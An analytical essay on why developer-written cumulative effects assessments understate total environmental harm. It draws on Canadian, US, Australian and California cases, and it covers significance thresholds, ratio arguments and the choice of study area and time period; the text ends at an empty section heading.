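# Why cumulative assessments written by developers understate total harm

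## How a developer assesses cumulative effects

Environmental assessment is a procedure for predicting how a proposed mine, dam, pipeline or other project would affect its surroundings, so that a public authority has the prediction before it allows or refuses the project. The United States made the procedure compulsory for federal decisions with the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, and many other countries followed. The act requires agencies to consider environmental effects but does not require any particular outcome, as the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that advises on the act, restates in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). An agency may therefore study a damaging project properly and then approve it.

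A developer is the company or agency that proposes a project. Much of the literature calls it the "proponent". In Canada, the developer carries out the studies, writes the impact statement and pays much of the cost. The federal Impact Assessment Agency or a review panel then examines the statement and writes a report, and ministers decide. Australia adds an outside check for coal seam gas and large coal mines. A statutory committee of scientists reviews the developer's work before the environment minister decides, according to Olagunju, Appiah and colleagues in *Cumulative effects assessment requirements in selected developed and developing countries*. In the United States, the federal agency is responsible for the assessment document, but since 2023 the law has directed agencies to set up procedures for project sponsors to write it. The Department of the Interior's *National Environmental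 Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) kept the department's provisions for documents that applicants and their contractors prepare.

All of this concerns project-level assessment, which is used to decide whether one project may go ahead. The outcomes people care about rarely depend on one project. In *Towards a New Paradigm for Cumulative Effects Management*, Kennett (1999) of the Canadian Institute of Resources Law gave the example of city air. A regulator may license emission sources one by one, but success is judged by what people breathe in, and every source contributes to that. Much damage also comes from changes too small to show up on their own, such as one more access road or filled patch of wetland.

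So lawmakers added cumulative effects to the procedure. The Council's regulations under the American act defined a cumulative impact as the result of adding the project's impact to that of "other past, present, and reasonably foreseeable future actions". Canada's first federal assessment statute, in force from 1995, required every project assessment to consider the effects likely to result from the project in combination with other projects or activities, past or future. Under either definition, a cumulative effect is the change that a project and all other influences together cause in something people value.

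Canada made this duty part of a process designed to review applications one at a time. Kennett explains that during the 1980s and 1990s, courts and legislators turned environmental assessment from a set of non-binding cabinet directives into law, with public notice, public input and the threat of litigation. Meanwhile, several governments cut the departments that did the slower work of land-use planning and monitoring, and Alberta let its regional planning process decline. Project assessment became the main tool for managing cumulative effects largely because the other tools had weakened.

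In the United States, the Council has since removed all its regulations under the act, including the definition, through an interim rule in February 2025 that it made final in January 2026. Individual agencies now follow their own procedures. In Canada, by contrast, every version of the federal legislation has contained the duty, as Blakley, Noble and MacLean note in *The Scope and Focus of Cumulative Effects and Regional Assessment*.

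### The steps, and who makes each choice

The Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Policy Framework for Assessing Cumulative Effects under the Impact Assessment Act* (2023) is Canada's current federal guidance and gives a fair picture of the work. The Agency is revising its guidance, though, and warns that the page may not reflect its current practice. Suppose a company wants to open a mine in the range of a caribou herd.

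The assessment begins with the choice of valued components, the things whose condition it will track, such as a caribou herd, a river's flow or a town's air. The Agency influences this choice through tailored guidelines, which the developer receives at the end of the planning phase, and the public and Indigenous communities can comment. But a component normally enters the cumulative part of the study only if the developer has predicted, in the project part, that some harm will remain after mitigation, meaning measures to avoid, reduce or make up for the harm. If the developer concludes that speed limits and seasonal closures will prevent all harm to the caribou, the herd can be dropped before anyone has looked at the effects of nearby logging. Under the guidance, however, the herd stays in if the prediction relies heavily on uncertain mitigation, or if the public or Indigenous communities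 have raised particular concern about cumulative effects on it.

The developer then sets the study's area and period and explains the choice, taking into account any direction from the Agency. The area has to be large enough to cover the combined effects on the herd, so it may extend far beyond the mine. The period should cover past and existing activities, as well as future ones that are certain or "reasonably foreseeable", the usual legal test for which future projects an assessment must include.

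The next step is to establish the baseline, the state against which the study measures change. Responsibility for this step is less clear. Kennett quotes a 1998 report by Canada's environment commissioner, which found that the statute did not settle a dispute over whether developers or governments should produce basic information about ecosystems. In practice, the developer does this work when nobody else has. The 2023 guidance acknowledges that present conditions already reflect many past activities, but it says only that describing earlier conditions can "at times" help. A developer can therefore start the caribou study from the herd as it is today.

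The developer also compiles the list of other projects, which covers only activities likely to affect the same valued component. The list must include future activities that are certain, for instance because the other company has its permits or is getting them. It should generally also include those that are reasonably foreseeable, for instance because the other company has publicly disclosed that it will apply for permits. An expansion plan that another company has kept internal would ordinarily be neither certain nor reasonably foreseeable.

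Once they have the list, the developer's specialists predict the combined effect. They may use computer models, data from comparable areas, and the knowledge of local and Indigenous communities. The Agency expects them to describe their methods, identify what rests on professional judgement, and consider possible effects even where data are limited. This work differs from ordinary assessment, which traces the consequences of a single pit or pipe. Kennett draws on a 1986 commentary by James Erckmann, who described cumulative assessment as pattern analysis, in which the analyst has to detect trends across a landscape and find critical thresholds before development crosses them.

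The developer again proposes the mitigation, limited to measures that are technically and economically feasible. The most helpful measure for the caribou may be closing another company's logging road, which the mine developer cannot do. In such cases, the guidance asks the developer to identify who has the authority to act and to report any commitment that party has made.

The last step is to judge whether the effect is significant, meaning large enough to weigh in the decision. Ideally, the assessor would have a significance threshold, a size above which an effect counts as significant, but often no official one exists. Under Canada's 1999 federal practitioners' guide, which Kennett reviews, the developer's specialists could suggest a threshold, consult agencies and experts about one, or report the effect and let the reviewing authority judge its significance. The government decides on the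 project, and the developer afterwards runs a follow-up programme to check the predictions.

Canada's Bill C-39 may soon change who makes some of these choices. In early December 2026, it had passed the House of Commons and was awaiting the Senate (Meyer, 2026, *Carney's Bill C-39 passes in House. What is it?*). The version the government tabled in September would give each project a single responsible authority to set the scope of the factors under review, decide which studies are required, and prepare or oversee the report, though the developer would still supply the studies (Mondaq, 2026, *Bill C-39 Aims To Speed Up Federal Reviews And Project Decisions*).

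### Contribution and total

Two different quantities are in play in these steps, and some notation keeps them apart. Let S be the set of all the other projects and activities that affect a valued component, and let H(S) be the harm they do to it together, measured from the state before any of them. With no projects at all the harm is zero. Now add project i. The aggregate harm, the harm done by all the activities together, becomes

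H(S ∪ {i}),

and the marginal contribution of project i, the harm with the project minus the harm without it and everything else held fixed, is

H(S ∪ {i}) − H(S).

Suppose the caribou herd once had 1,000 animals and has already lost 400 to roads, wells and logging. If the mine would reduce the herd by another 20, its marginal contribution is 20 and the aggregate harm is 420.

Critics who say that developers' assessments "understate cumulative effects" may mean any of three things, which they often conflate. The first is that the developer underestimates its own contribution. For example, it reports a loss of 10 caribou instead of 20 because it assumes its mitigation will work better than it does. The second is that the developer underestimates the total. It correctly reports its own 20 but gives a total of 150 instead of 420, because it omitted the logging roads or counted only the last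 ten years. The third is that the developer reports both 20 and 420 correctly but concludes that the mine is acceptable because 20 is small, when what matters for the herd is whether the remaining 580 caribou can sustain themselves.

These complaints need different evidence and different remedies. Testing the first means comparing the developer's forecasts with what happened after construction. Testing the second requires an independent count of everything that affects the herd. Measurement can't settle the third, because it is about which number the decision should be based on.

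Leaving out other projects can also make a developer understate its own effect. If harms simply add up, the mine reduces the herd by 20 animals whatever the loggers do, and a developer who ignores the loggers still gets its own contribution right. But Kennett notes that the scientific literature also recognises amplifying effects, threshold effects and surprises. Suppose logging has already closed every migration route except the one through the mine site. The mine may then eliminate most of the remaining herd, and a developer who leaves out the logging will miss most of its own effect and understate the total.

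American officials and their critics have been arguing over these same two quantities. WilmerHale's *Department of the Interior Finalizes NEPA Procedures* (2026) reports the department's position that "cumulative" analysis should focus on the incremental change from the proposed action, which is the marginal contribution, and that this was the rule even under the 1978 regulations. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026) describes the same rule as removing the requirement for cumulative analysis. The department's new handbook, which the law firm Perkins Coie quotes, allows bureaus to analyse the effects of other projects but does not require them to. A bureau that leaves those projects out calculates H({i}), the harm the proposed project would do on its own. This equals the marginal contribution when harms add up, but can be far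 below it when they don't.

### Kennett's account of the standard model

Environmental assessment has trouble accounting for cumulative effects, even where the law requires it to consider them. Kennett looks for the reason in the design of the process, which he calls the conventional environmental assessment paradigm and describes by three characteristics. First, it is reactive and project-specific. A review starts only when somebody applies, and it aims to decide whether that one project is acceptable and on what conditions. Second, the developer drives the process and supplies most of the information and analysis. Third, it operates largely without a plan, so decision-makers often have no regional policy that sets out how much development, or how much loss, the public is prepared to accept.

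Environmental law can work differently. New Zealand's Resource Management Act 1991 includes cumulative effects in its definition of an effect, and regional and district councils write the policies and plans that frame decisions on individual applications. In theory, then, the councils consider the total effect before a developer applies. Queensland designates "cumulative management areas" for groundwater and requires regular predictions of the impacts within them, although Olagunju and colleagues judge its protection of groundwater-dependent ecosystems to be relatively weak. Canada's 2019 act allows regional assessments, but only at the environment minister's discretion, and it gives no guidance on how later project assessments should use the results. Kennett's description, now more than 25 years old, still fits the Canadian system rather well.

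From the three characteristics he derives four problems:

1. The exclusion of individually insignificant but cumulatively important activities, which the process screens out by design.
2. The inadequacy of baseline data and analysis.
3. The absence of criteria for determining the significance of cumulative effects.
4. The limited array of management options, since a project review gives little leverage over anything except the project.

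Kennett calls these problems "structural", meaning that they are "inherent in the design and operation" of the process, or that solving them takes policy measures that nobody can deliver from inside it. More diligent assessors would not remove them. He contrasts this with the most common criticism of cumulative assessments, that they cover too small an area and too short a period. He writes that such limits are "arbitrary in practice and elastic in principle", so they may not be insurmountable, since an assessor could always study a larger area or a longer period.

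Kennett's main test of the claim is the 1999 practitioners' guide, which he considers the most ambitious recent attempt to improve cumulative assessment from within. The guide acknowledges that project-by-project review usually cannot deal with the regional "nibbling" of many small activities, that the lack of thresholds often hinders assessment, and that it is generally unreasonable to make one developer mitigate the effects of others. It gives practical advice on collecting baseline data but does not address whether governments should supply them. These admissions carry weight because the responsible federal agency published the guide to make the process work. They are evidence about what the process can handle, but they don't show how far any particular assessment understated the harm that followed. Kennett relies on law, practitioners' testimony and a number of Canadian cases, and does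 not count wrong predictions.

He also does not sort his four problems by the three complaints, and the problems are not spread evenly across them. Excluding small activities makes S too short and therefore the total too low. Poor baseline data can distort the total or the developer's contribution, in principle making either too high or too low. Without criteria for significance, even a developer with both numbers right has nothing to compare the total with, and the small contribution is easier to judge. The limited range of management options is hardly an error of estimation, because a review panel could know the exact total harm to caribou and still have power over only the mine.

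## How many small findings can hide a large total

Small findings don't have to mislead anyone about the total. Suppose projects arrive in a region one after another, and each developer accurately reports its marginal contribution, starting from the true state of the region on the day it applies. Let H₀ be the harm before the first project, which is zero, H₁ the harm with the first project in place, H₂ the harm with the first two, and so on up to Hₙ. The first developer reports H₁ − H₀, the second H₂ − H₁, and the last Hₙ − Hₙ₋₁. Together the reports come to

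(H₁ − H₀) + (H₂ − H₁) + … + (Hₙ − Hₙ₋₁) = Hₙ − H₀ = Hₙ,

because every intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is exactly the aggregate harm. The harms themselves don't have to be additive for this to work. It holds for amplifying effects and for thresholds, and for any order of arrival, although the order can change how much each developer reports.

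The total may disappear because each developer compares its own contribution with a significance threshold, often one it chose itself, and drops the contribution if it falls below. Suppose forty projects each remove 10 animals from the herd of 1,000 caribou. If the threshold is 20 animals, each developer correctly reports a loss of 10 and concludes that the loss is not significant. An official who reads only the conclusions sees forty findings of no significant effect, while the herd has shrunk by 400.

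Nobody in this example made a mistake about caribou. The official could find the total of 400 by adding up the forty figures, but someone has to be assigned to do that.

The total is also lost when each developer assesses its project in isolation and reports H({i}), the harm that project would do on its own. These figures sum to the total harm only if the harms are additive.

### Two projects on one stream

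*The Impotence of Cumulative Effects Assessment in Canada* (Duinker and Greig, 2006) gives an example of how badly assessing projects in isolation can go wrong. The fish in a stream show no effects until users take more than 70% of the flow. One project would draw 40% and another 35%. Either alone would leave the fish unharmed, but together they would take 75%, with devastating effects on the fish.

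Call that harm D. The developers' findings then depend on their method and, if they use the right method, on who applies first:

| Method | Order | First developer finds | Second developer finds | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start from the stream as it is | 40% project, then 35% project | 0 | D | D |
| Start from the stream as it is | 35% project, then 40% project | 0 | D | D |
| Assess each project alone | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 |

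If the 40% project comes first, a careful second developer starts with 60% of the flow, sees that its own project would leave only 25%, and reports the whole of D as its marginal contribution. If the 35% project comes first, the second developer starts with 65% and also ends at 25%. This forecast is correct, though it may seem unfair to attribute all of D to whichever project comes second. It is also useful, because the second developer can keep the fish safe by taking five percentage points less of the flow.

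The first developer's zero is also accurate. But if the other project is certain or reasonably foreseeable, a good first assessment has to include it and report a total of D. If nobody has heard of the other project, the first developer can honestly report only that its own project does no harm. It would also help the regulator to know that the amount of water users can still safely take has fallen from 70% of the flow to 30% (or to 35%, if the smaller project came first). A figure for harm does not show this, because the fish are still unharmed.

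A project with no significant effect of its own can still contribute to a significant cumulative effect. Duinker and Greig use the stream to refute the opposite argument, which they call persuasive at first and which developers can use to defend assessing each project alone. Canada's current guidance comes close to the same reasoning by normally letting a developer drop a valued component if the developer predicts no remaining harm to it. Both developers on the stream could drop the fish at that step, the second by modelling its intake as if the first did not exist.

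Duinker and Greig use a project's "impact" to mean its marginal contribution, with existing projects in place. They also warn that it is "patently wrong" to treat cumulative effects as the sum of separately analysed effects. The adding-up result is consistent with this warning because it applies only when each developer takes the earlier projects into account. Adding up isolated assessments can exaggerate the total. If two projects would each destroy the same spawning bed, the sum would count its loss twice.

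The stream is hypothetical, and Duinker and Greig say they wrote from career experience rather than a formal review of assessments. Their example assumes that someone knows the threshold. In practice, they write, thresholds are difficult and sometimes impossible to determine, and assessors may have to assume that harm rises in a straight line. On this stream, that assumption would attribute some harm to the first project and too little to the second.

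### Projects that nobody assesses

The adding-up result requires a report from every activity, but most small activities never produce one. At the screening stage, officials decide whether a proposal needs a full assessment, a brief one or none. Canada's 1995 statute came with a list of exempt project types, whose effects the government deemed insignificant, and Alberta had its own exemption list. Kennett thinks exempting projects "makes eminent sense" for a process as slow and expensive as environmental assessment, since no government could run a full review for every access road. As a result, harm that comes mainly from access roads largely escapes assessment.

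Noble (2010), in *Cumulative Environmental Effects and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, reports that about 99% of Canada's federal assessments at the time were "screenings", the most basic kind, which the government meant for routine projects with little uncertainty. He describes a 1,940-square-kilometre area in southwest Saskatchewan, with native prairie and active sand dunes, that had about 1,500 gas wells and more than 3,000 kilometres of roads and trails. Only five proposals there had gone through full assessment. One proposal can cover many wells, so these figures don't show what share of wells escaped assessment. All five assessments concluded that the effects were not significant, and none discussed cumulative effects.

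Officials apply screening to large projects too. In 2007, Saskatchewan's highways ministry received a permit to twin about 110 kilometres of highway without any environmental assessment, on the view that good construction practice would prevent significant effects. Noble cites a later study by Nielsen, who found more than 120 wetlands wholly or partly inside the construction zone. Another count found 458 wetlands within 500 metres of the road, with a total area of 1,115 hectares, that were at risk of losing some of their functions. These figures don't show how many wetlands the highway damaged, but an assessor could have counted the wetlands at risk before construction started.

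Australia's Environment Protection and Biodiversity Conservation Act relies on people who plan to clear land to refer their plans to the federal government if the clearing is likely to have a significant impact on a protected species. *Lots of loss with little scrutiny* (Ward et al., 2019) combined remote-sensing data on forest and woodland with the distributions of 1,638 threatened species, migratory species and threatened ecological communities. It found that people cleared more than 7.7 million hectares of potential habitat across the country between 2000 and 2017, and that nobody referred over 93% of this clearing for federal assessment, so the federal process produced no finding on roughly 7.2 million hectares. The Mount Cooper striped skink lost 25% of its potential habitat, which Michelle Ward called alarming in the University of Queensland's *Threatened species habitat destruction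 shows federal laws are broken* (2019).

Potential habitat is land where a species could live, so the study does not count lost animals. The 93% figure combines clearing that was too minor to need a referral with clearing that landholders should have referred but didn't. Ward and colleagues put much of the blame on weak enforcement. If they are right, a government could fix part of the problem under existing law. None of the unreferred clearing entered a federal assessment, whether or not it was legal, so adding up the assessments could not have produced the national total.

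Even when a project is assessed, the assessor may leave an affected species out of the analysis. *Mining and Impact Assessment Final Report* (2026), a study of mining and caribou in Yukon, found that the territory's assessment board relied on wildlife maps that left out calving habitat and entire herds. In at least 14% and perhaps 19% of cases, the board wrongly found that a project did not overlap with caribou habitat and concluded that it would have no impact. All of those projects were approved. These percentages do not measure how many caribou were lost to the mines. Better maps would correct this mistake, but they would not affect projects that an exemption list excuses from assessment.

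Would it be enough to abolish the exemptions? Roger Creasey's 1998 master's thesis at the University of Calgary, which Kennett summarises, suggests that it would not. Creasey studied how Alberta approved oil and gas well sites, thousands of them each year. A single site requires a clearing and an access road, and it hardly matters to a region. Many sites together, along with logging, pipelines and motorised recreation, break up habitat and let people into places that were once remote. Creasey found six administrative barriers to considering those combined effects:

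1. Alberta's regulations exempted applications for individual well sites from environmental assessment.
2. The Alberta Energy and Utilities Board, which approved the wells, could no longer check effectively for cumulative effects in sensitive areas, because it had sped up its procedure to cope with more applications and less money.
3. Much of the combined effect came from other people's decisions, which regulators and developers found hard to address.
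4. No policy or land-use plan set objectives for public land, or priorities and thresholds for developing it.
5. The environmental information that an assessor would need was often unavailable.
6. Several agencies each took a small part of the decision, so none of them was accountable for the total.

Only the first of these barriers is the exemption. If Alberta had abolished it, the Board would have received thousands more assessments a year, but there would still have been no threshold to compare them with and no agency responsible for adding them up. A bigger budget could have removed the second barrier and reduced the fifth, so those two are less clearly structural than the rest. Creasey's thesis covers one province and one industry. It explains why nobody looked at the combined effect but doesn't estimate its size.

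### The tyranny of small decisions

Creasey's sixth barrier is a case of what economists call the tyranny of small decisions. The phrase comes from Kahn's *The tyranny of small decisions* (1966), an article about market failure. In a passage that Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) reproduces, Kahn imagines a hundred consumers who each choose some option x, and so cause the market to make a large decision X, equal to 100x. The same hundred people might not have voted for X if asked. Kahn blamed the narrow context in which each consumer chooses, even though each may have been right about their own purchase.

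Odum's *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1982) applied the idea to ecology, with examples that included the loss of prime farmland, acid rain and the mismanagement of the Florida Everglades. One of his examples, which Olszynski (2023) quotes in a discussion of Canadian law, is a lake that slowly fills with nutrients until the water lacks the oxygen that aquatic life needs. Hardly anyone chooses this outcome, which happens as towns add sewage outfalls one at a time and as more houses, highways and fields drain into the lake. Olszynski adds that Canadian courts have long called cumulative effects "death by a thousand cuts", and cites a case from 1982.

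Kahn's claim is weaker than the word "tyranny" suggests, because he says only that people might not have voted for the outcome. Albertans may well have wanted the gas badly enough to accept the roads and clearings that came with it, so a large accumulated loss doesn't show that the public would have refused it. The well-site procedure had no step at which someone asked about all the wells together. Odum's ideal was a system of nested decisions, with individuals and small groups deciding at the lowest level and local and state governments at higher ones. The official who adds up the forty caribou reports would belong at one of those higher levels.

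### The ratio argument

A developer can also acknowledge the total and use it to make its own contribution look small. The developer argues that its contribution is insignificant because it is a small fraction of the existing problem. California's judges came to call this argument the "ratio theory".

Comparing a project's harm with earlier losses makes the project look less important as those losses grow. If the caribou herd has lost 400 of its 1,000 animals and a mine would remove another 20, the new loss equals 5% of the earlier one. If the herd has already lost 900, the same 20 animals equal only 2.2% of the earlier loss. But the mine would then remove a fifth of the 100 remaining caribou, compared with a thirtieth of the 600 remaining in the first case.

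*Kings County Farm Bureau v. City of Hanford* (1990), a California appeal court decision, concerned a coal-burning power plant that a company called GWF wanted to build in the San Joaquin Valley, where the air already violated the ozone standard. California's environmental quality act requires an environmental impact report for projects that may have significant effects. The report for this plant said it would emit few precursors, the pollutants from which ozone forms, compared with all the other sources in Kings County. It therefore called the plant's effect on ozone immeasurable and insignificant. It also calculated that GWF's projects in the area would contribute less than one percent of emissions. The report conceded that energy development across the valley might have a substantial combined effect on ozone, but still found the plant's own addition insignificant.

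GWF defended this by pointing to the word "incremental" in the state's definition of a cumulative impact. It argued that the analysis should measure what one project adds, and that one small addition is insignificant. The judges relied on a different phrase in the same guidelines, under which cumulative impacts can come from "individually minor but collectively significant projects". They objected that under the ratio theory, "the greater the overall problem, the less significance a project has". They held that the right question was whether any additional amount of precursors should count as significant, given how serious the ozone problem already was. According to a letter from the state attorney general's office, developers were planning about 116 similar plants in the valley, and many of those developers could have made the same argument as GWF.

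The court found the same kind of subdivision inside the project. The report's writers compared emissions from the plant's stack with a set of regulatory levels, and separately considered emissions from the trucks or trains that would bring the coal. Because neither exceeded the levels, the writers presumed that the plant would have no significant impact on air quality. The judges said that nobody may avoid the act by chopping a project into "bite-size pieces". They did not say that the combined emissions would automatically have been significant, because the levels were made for stationary sources such as stacks.

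The plant's water use could also be accurately described as small or large, depending on the comparison. The report presented the plant's 444 acre-feet a year as a 5.2% increase in the city's water use. The local water district objected that this blended the plant's use with everyone else's, and that the three-acre site would use fifty times as much water as the average for urban and farm land of that size.

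Seven years later, in *Los Angeles Unified School Dist. v. City of Los Angeles* (1997), another California court applied the reasoning to traffic noise. The existing level was 72 decibels, already above the recommended maximum of 70, and the project would add another 2.8 to 3.3. An increase of 3 decibels roughly doubles the sound energy, so the project would have added about as much as all the existing sources combined. The city's report called the increase insignificant because the area was already too loud, but the court rejected that finding.

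Guidelines the state government adopted in 1998 let an agency treat a project's contribution as *de minimis*, or too small to matter, if environmental conditions would be essentially the same with or without the project. In 2002, the court in *Communities for a Better Environment v. California Resources Agency* struck down this rule, though the judges conceded that it looked reasonable on its face. The rule compared one project's addition with the combined effect of all the others, so the need for a cumulative analysis would shrink as the problem grew. The judges also declined to save the rule by reading "de minimis" as an absolute amount, because that would again mean considering the project's effect in isolation.

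The state had a serious worry behind its rule. If every addition to an existing problem counted as significant, almost any new building in a valley with bad air would need a full impact report, however little it emitted, entirely because of what other people had done. The court also rejected that outcome, writing that the "one [additional] molecule rule" is not the law. An agency still has to ask whether the combined effect is significant and whether the project's own addition is considerable in that context. The worse the existing problem, the lower the threshold for the project's addition should be.

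In California, an agency can approve a project despite a finding of significance if it finds that the developer will mitigate or avoid the harm, or states publicly that specific benefits outweigh it. So the court's sliding threshold determines when officials must examine and justify a small addition. It is a good guide to the harm itself in cases like the stream, where each further withdrawal is more dangerous than the one before. Some harms level off instead. Once drainage has driven every bird out of a marsh, draining another hectare drives out no more, and a developer who reports a tiny marginal contribution to the loss of birds is correct. A low threshold can still be good policy there, for instance because officials hope to restore the marsh, but not because the next project does more damage.

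Practitioners found the ruling hard to apply. Charlie Bull, who ran an environmental consulting firm in San Diego, told CP&DR, a California planning newsletter, that he could see the standard was not the one-molecule rule but found it hard to tell what it was. Maureen Gorsen, a former lawyer for the agency that wrote the guidelines, said nobody knew what "cumulatively considerable" meant. The judges had said the threshold must fall as conditions get worse, but did not say by how much.

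## The developer's choice of area, period and yardstick

The California judges wanted the threshold for a project's addition to fall as conditions get worse. But a threshold often applies to a percentage, which depends on what the assessor divides by. Suppose a mine would clear 500 hectares of caribou habitat. The assessor could correctly report that as 10% of a 5,000-hectare study area or 0.5% of a 100,000-hectare one.

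A large study area therefore dilutes the project's share, while a small one leaves out other projects. If the mine is the only project within the 5,000 hectares, the developer can report that the mine's effects have nothing to combine with, even if there is heavy logging just across the boundary.

### Using two areas at once

A developer can understate cumulative harm by counting the habitat lost to projects within a small area and dividing it by a larger area. Suppose an assessment reports two percentages of the larger area: the habitat removed by the developer's project, and the habitat removed by all the projects counted, including that one. Enlarging the area used for division lowers both percentages if the assessment still counts the same projects. If the developer has to use the same area for counting and dividing, enlarging it also brings in more projects, so the combined percentage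 may stay high.

Say the whole 100,000 hectares was once habitat, and other companies have cleared 29,500 of them, all outside the 5,000 hectares around the mine:

| Area used for dividing | Area used for listing projects | Mine's share | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 ha | 100,000 ha | 0.5% | 30% |
| 5,000 ha | 5,000 ha | 10% | 10% |
| 100,000 ha | 5,000 ha | 0.5% | 0.5% |

In the last row, the developer looks for other projects near the mine, finds none, and divides the mine's own 500 hectares by the area of the whole region. With a significance threshold of 5%, a reviewer would notice the state of the region from the first row and the mine's local damage from the second. Neither figure in the last row is close to the threshold.

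This can happen without bad faith. A wildlife specialist might divide by the herd's full range because the herd uses all of it. A colleague might list the projects within ten kilometres because only their noise and dust would overlap with the mine's. Each choice is defensible by itself. The mismatch is easy to miss because, as Duinker and Greig complain, developers tend to write an ordinary project assessment first and then "tack on a token" cumulative chapter.

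The sensible area is the one the valued component depends on, such as a herd's range or a river's basin. Duinker and Greig want such regions used instead of administrative districts. One assessment may then need several areas, because the caribou range farther than the dust spreads. Even in the right area, the percentage of land lost can misrepresent the harm. If the 500 hectares include the herd's calving ground, losing 0.5% of the land could reduce the number of calves by far more than 0.5%.

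### Short periods and long averages

The length of the study matters in the same way. Suppose the mine's roads let hunters in, and this costs the herd one animal a year for twenty years. A study that looks five years ahead reports a loss of five. If a second mine opens in the eighth year and costs the herd another 30 animals, the five-year study omits those too, and the developer reports a combined future loss of five caribou when the true figure is 50. (The starting date matters as well, since it determines which past losses count.)

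Whether a herd or a fish stock will survive has to be judged over decades. Duinker and Greig write that assessors in Canada often look only a few years ahead and may miss important pressures from developments just beyond that horizon. They list this among the main faults of Canadian practice.

Averaging over a long period can make harm look smaller. In the stream from the last section, two projects together draw 75% of the flow and kill the fish. If they draw water only in the driest month, and that month carries 2% of the year's water, they still kill the fish but take only 1.5% of the annual flow.

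Real projects have uneven schedules like this. Terra Nova is an oil field on the Grand Banks, off Newfoundland, which a federal panel reviewed in 1997. Oil wells also bring up "produced water", which carries oil, metals and chemicals. According to the Canadian Environmental Assessment Agency's *Report of the Terra Nova Development Project Environmental Assessment Panel*, the project would release more than 67 million cubic metres of it. The field would release little at first and much more later, as the oil ran down. A study of only the opening years would miss most of this water, and an average over the life of the field would hide the late peak. The panel pointed out that the effects would concentrate in the later stages, though it did not accuse the developers of either mistake.

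### Which caribou, and how many are too many

Before calculating a percentage, the developer has to define the valued component. The mine in the earlier example would remove 20 of the 600 caribou left in the herd, or 3.3%. If the developer defines the component as the regional population, and the region has 10,000 caribou in a dozen herds, the same 20 animals are 0.2%. The local herd could die out and the regional population would fall by only 6%. Duinker and Greig write that the size of a project's contribution depends on whether the component is a regional population or individual animals.

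The wider definition is sometimes the right one. If caribou move freely between herds, animals from neighbouring herds may replace those the mine kills, and the regional number is then the better guide. This replacement won't happen if each herd keeps to its own range. A biologist can find out whether the herds mix, but that doesn't settle whether the people who live near the herd should accept its loss.

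Kennett illustrates this with a region that would lose half its grizzly bear habitat. The loss may be very significant if grizzlies are scarce and people value them highly, but it may not be if neighbouring areas have plenty of bears or people care little about them. He thinks a private mining or forestry company is badly placed to decide how much society values its bears. But when the government has set no objective, the company has to assume one to finish its assessment.

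A percentage threshold makes the definition of the population matter more. If an effect becomes significant at 1% of the population, the limit is six animals for the local herd and 100 for the region. The mine affects 20 caribou, which is well over the local limit and far below the regional one.

### The 1% test at Terra Nova

The Terra Nova developers used such a threshold, typically defining a significant effect as one that touched 1% of a population or of the environment's carrying capacity, meaning the number of animals it can support. They also considered effects on valued or endangered species when judging significance. For toxicity, they used the dose that kills an organism.

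The panel, whose report the Canadian Environmental Assessment Agency published, praised the developers' statement as comprehensive and well documented. However, it called these definitions "blunt instruments" that looked clear at face value but failed to deal properly with cumulative impacts. It also thought the 1% criterion was often unworkable because nobody knew the size of the affected populations precisely enough. "Marine sciences cannot measure any population to 1% precision," it wrote.

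If a count of 10,000 seabirds may be wrong by 10% in either direction, it will not reveal a loss of 100 birds. This is a serious defect in a threshold, because no later count could refute a developer's prediction of a loss below 1%. The toxicity test had a similar gap, since a fish can survive a dose and still grow or breed less well. The panel wanted monitoring to include such sub-lethal effects and warned that effects too small to detect with the existing criteria might still matter biologically.

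As with the forty caribou projects, losses that each fall below a threshold like this can add up to a large total. Forty successive losses of 0.9% would leave a population about 30% smaller.

Distance was also in dispute. The developers estimated that most effects of their drilling waste would be measurable only within 250 metres of the wells. The federal fisheries department called such predictions optimistic, and the panel noted that recent studies had found effects farther out, which monitoring limited to 250 metres would miss. The panel recommended monitoring beyond the distances where earlier studies had detected effects, including in water where the waste might mix with waste from Hibernia, another oil project on the Grand Banks.

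The two sides also disagreed about which activities belonged in the cumulative analysis. The developers wanted to consider only specific, planned petroleum projects on the Grand Banks. Other participants wanted to add the fishery, where groundfish stocks had recently collapsed. Limiting the analysis to one type of activity excludes harm just as a small study area does, and here it would have left out fishing, one of the largest human pressures on those waters.

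The panel asked the offshore petroleum board to discuss the criteria with experts at a workshop, but did not propose a better threshold. Kennett cites the case to show how hard it is for developers to decide on their own which effects are significant, since the thresholds they choose may look arbitrary or self-serving.

### When a project exceeds the threshold

A threshold set by someone other than the developer should be harder to manipulate. *The Insignificance of Thresholds in Environmental Impact Assessment* (Murray, Wong and colleagues, 2018) reviewed ten recent assessments in British Columbia and scored how each one reached its findings of significance. Assessors applied quantitative thresholds to fewer than 10% of the valued components. They most often relied on reasoned argument, and they very rarely found an effect significant.

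Every time a predicted effect exceeded a quantitative threshold, the assessors called it not significant. Jackie Lerner, one of the researchers, said in UBC Science's *New environmental assessment law is an opportunity to put public trust back* that the thresholds covered things like air quality, water quality and human health, and that one would expect an effect above them to count as significant.

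Murray and colleagues found several kinds of justification, often used together. Some assessors pointed to the scale of the effect in space or time. Others said that conditions already exceeded the threshold before the project, which is close to the argument the court rejected in the Los Angeles noise case. Others cited uncertainty in the model or switched to a less strict threshold. The argument from scale depends on the area and period the developer chose. A developer who chooses a large study area can more easily say that pollution exceeds the limit in only a small part of it.

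Some of these justifications may have been sound. If dust exceeds a limit for one afternoon at a fence where nobody lives, an assessor could reasonably call that insignificant. It is harder to believe that all of them were sound. Still, the study covers ten assessments in one province, and the exceedances all come from the small minority of components that had a quantitative threshold. It measures how assessors classified their predictions but doesn't show how much harm followed.

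Hegmann (2019), who led the writing of Canada's 1999 practitioners' guide, published a critique under the same title. He objected that the study overlooked the complexity of these judgements and regulators' independent review of them. Complexity is a fair point, but it should push at least some borderline effects towards a finding of significance. Regulators review the developer's finding after it has been made, so their review can't explain it.

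### Studies of scale

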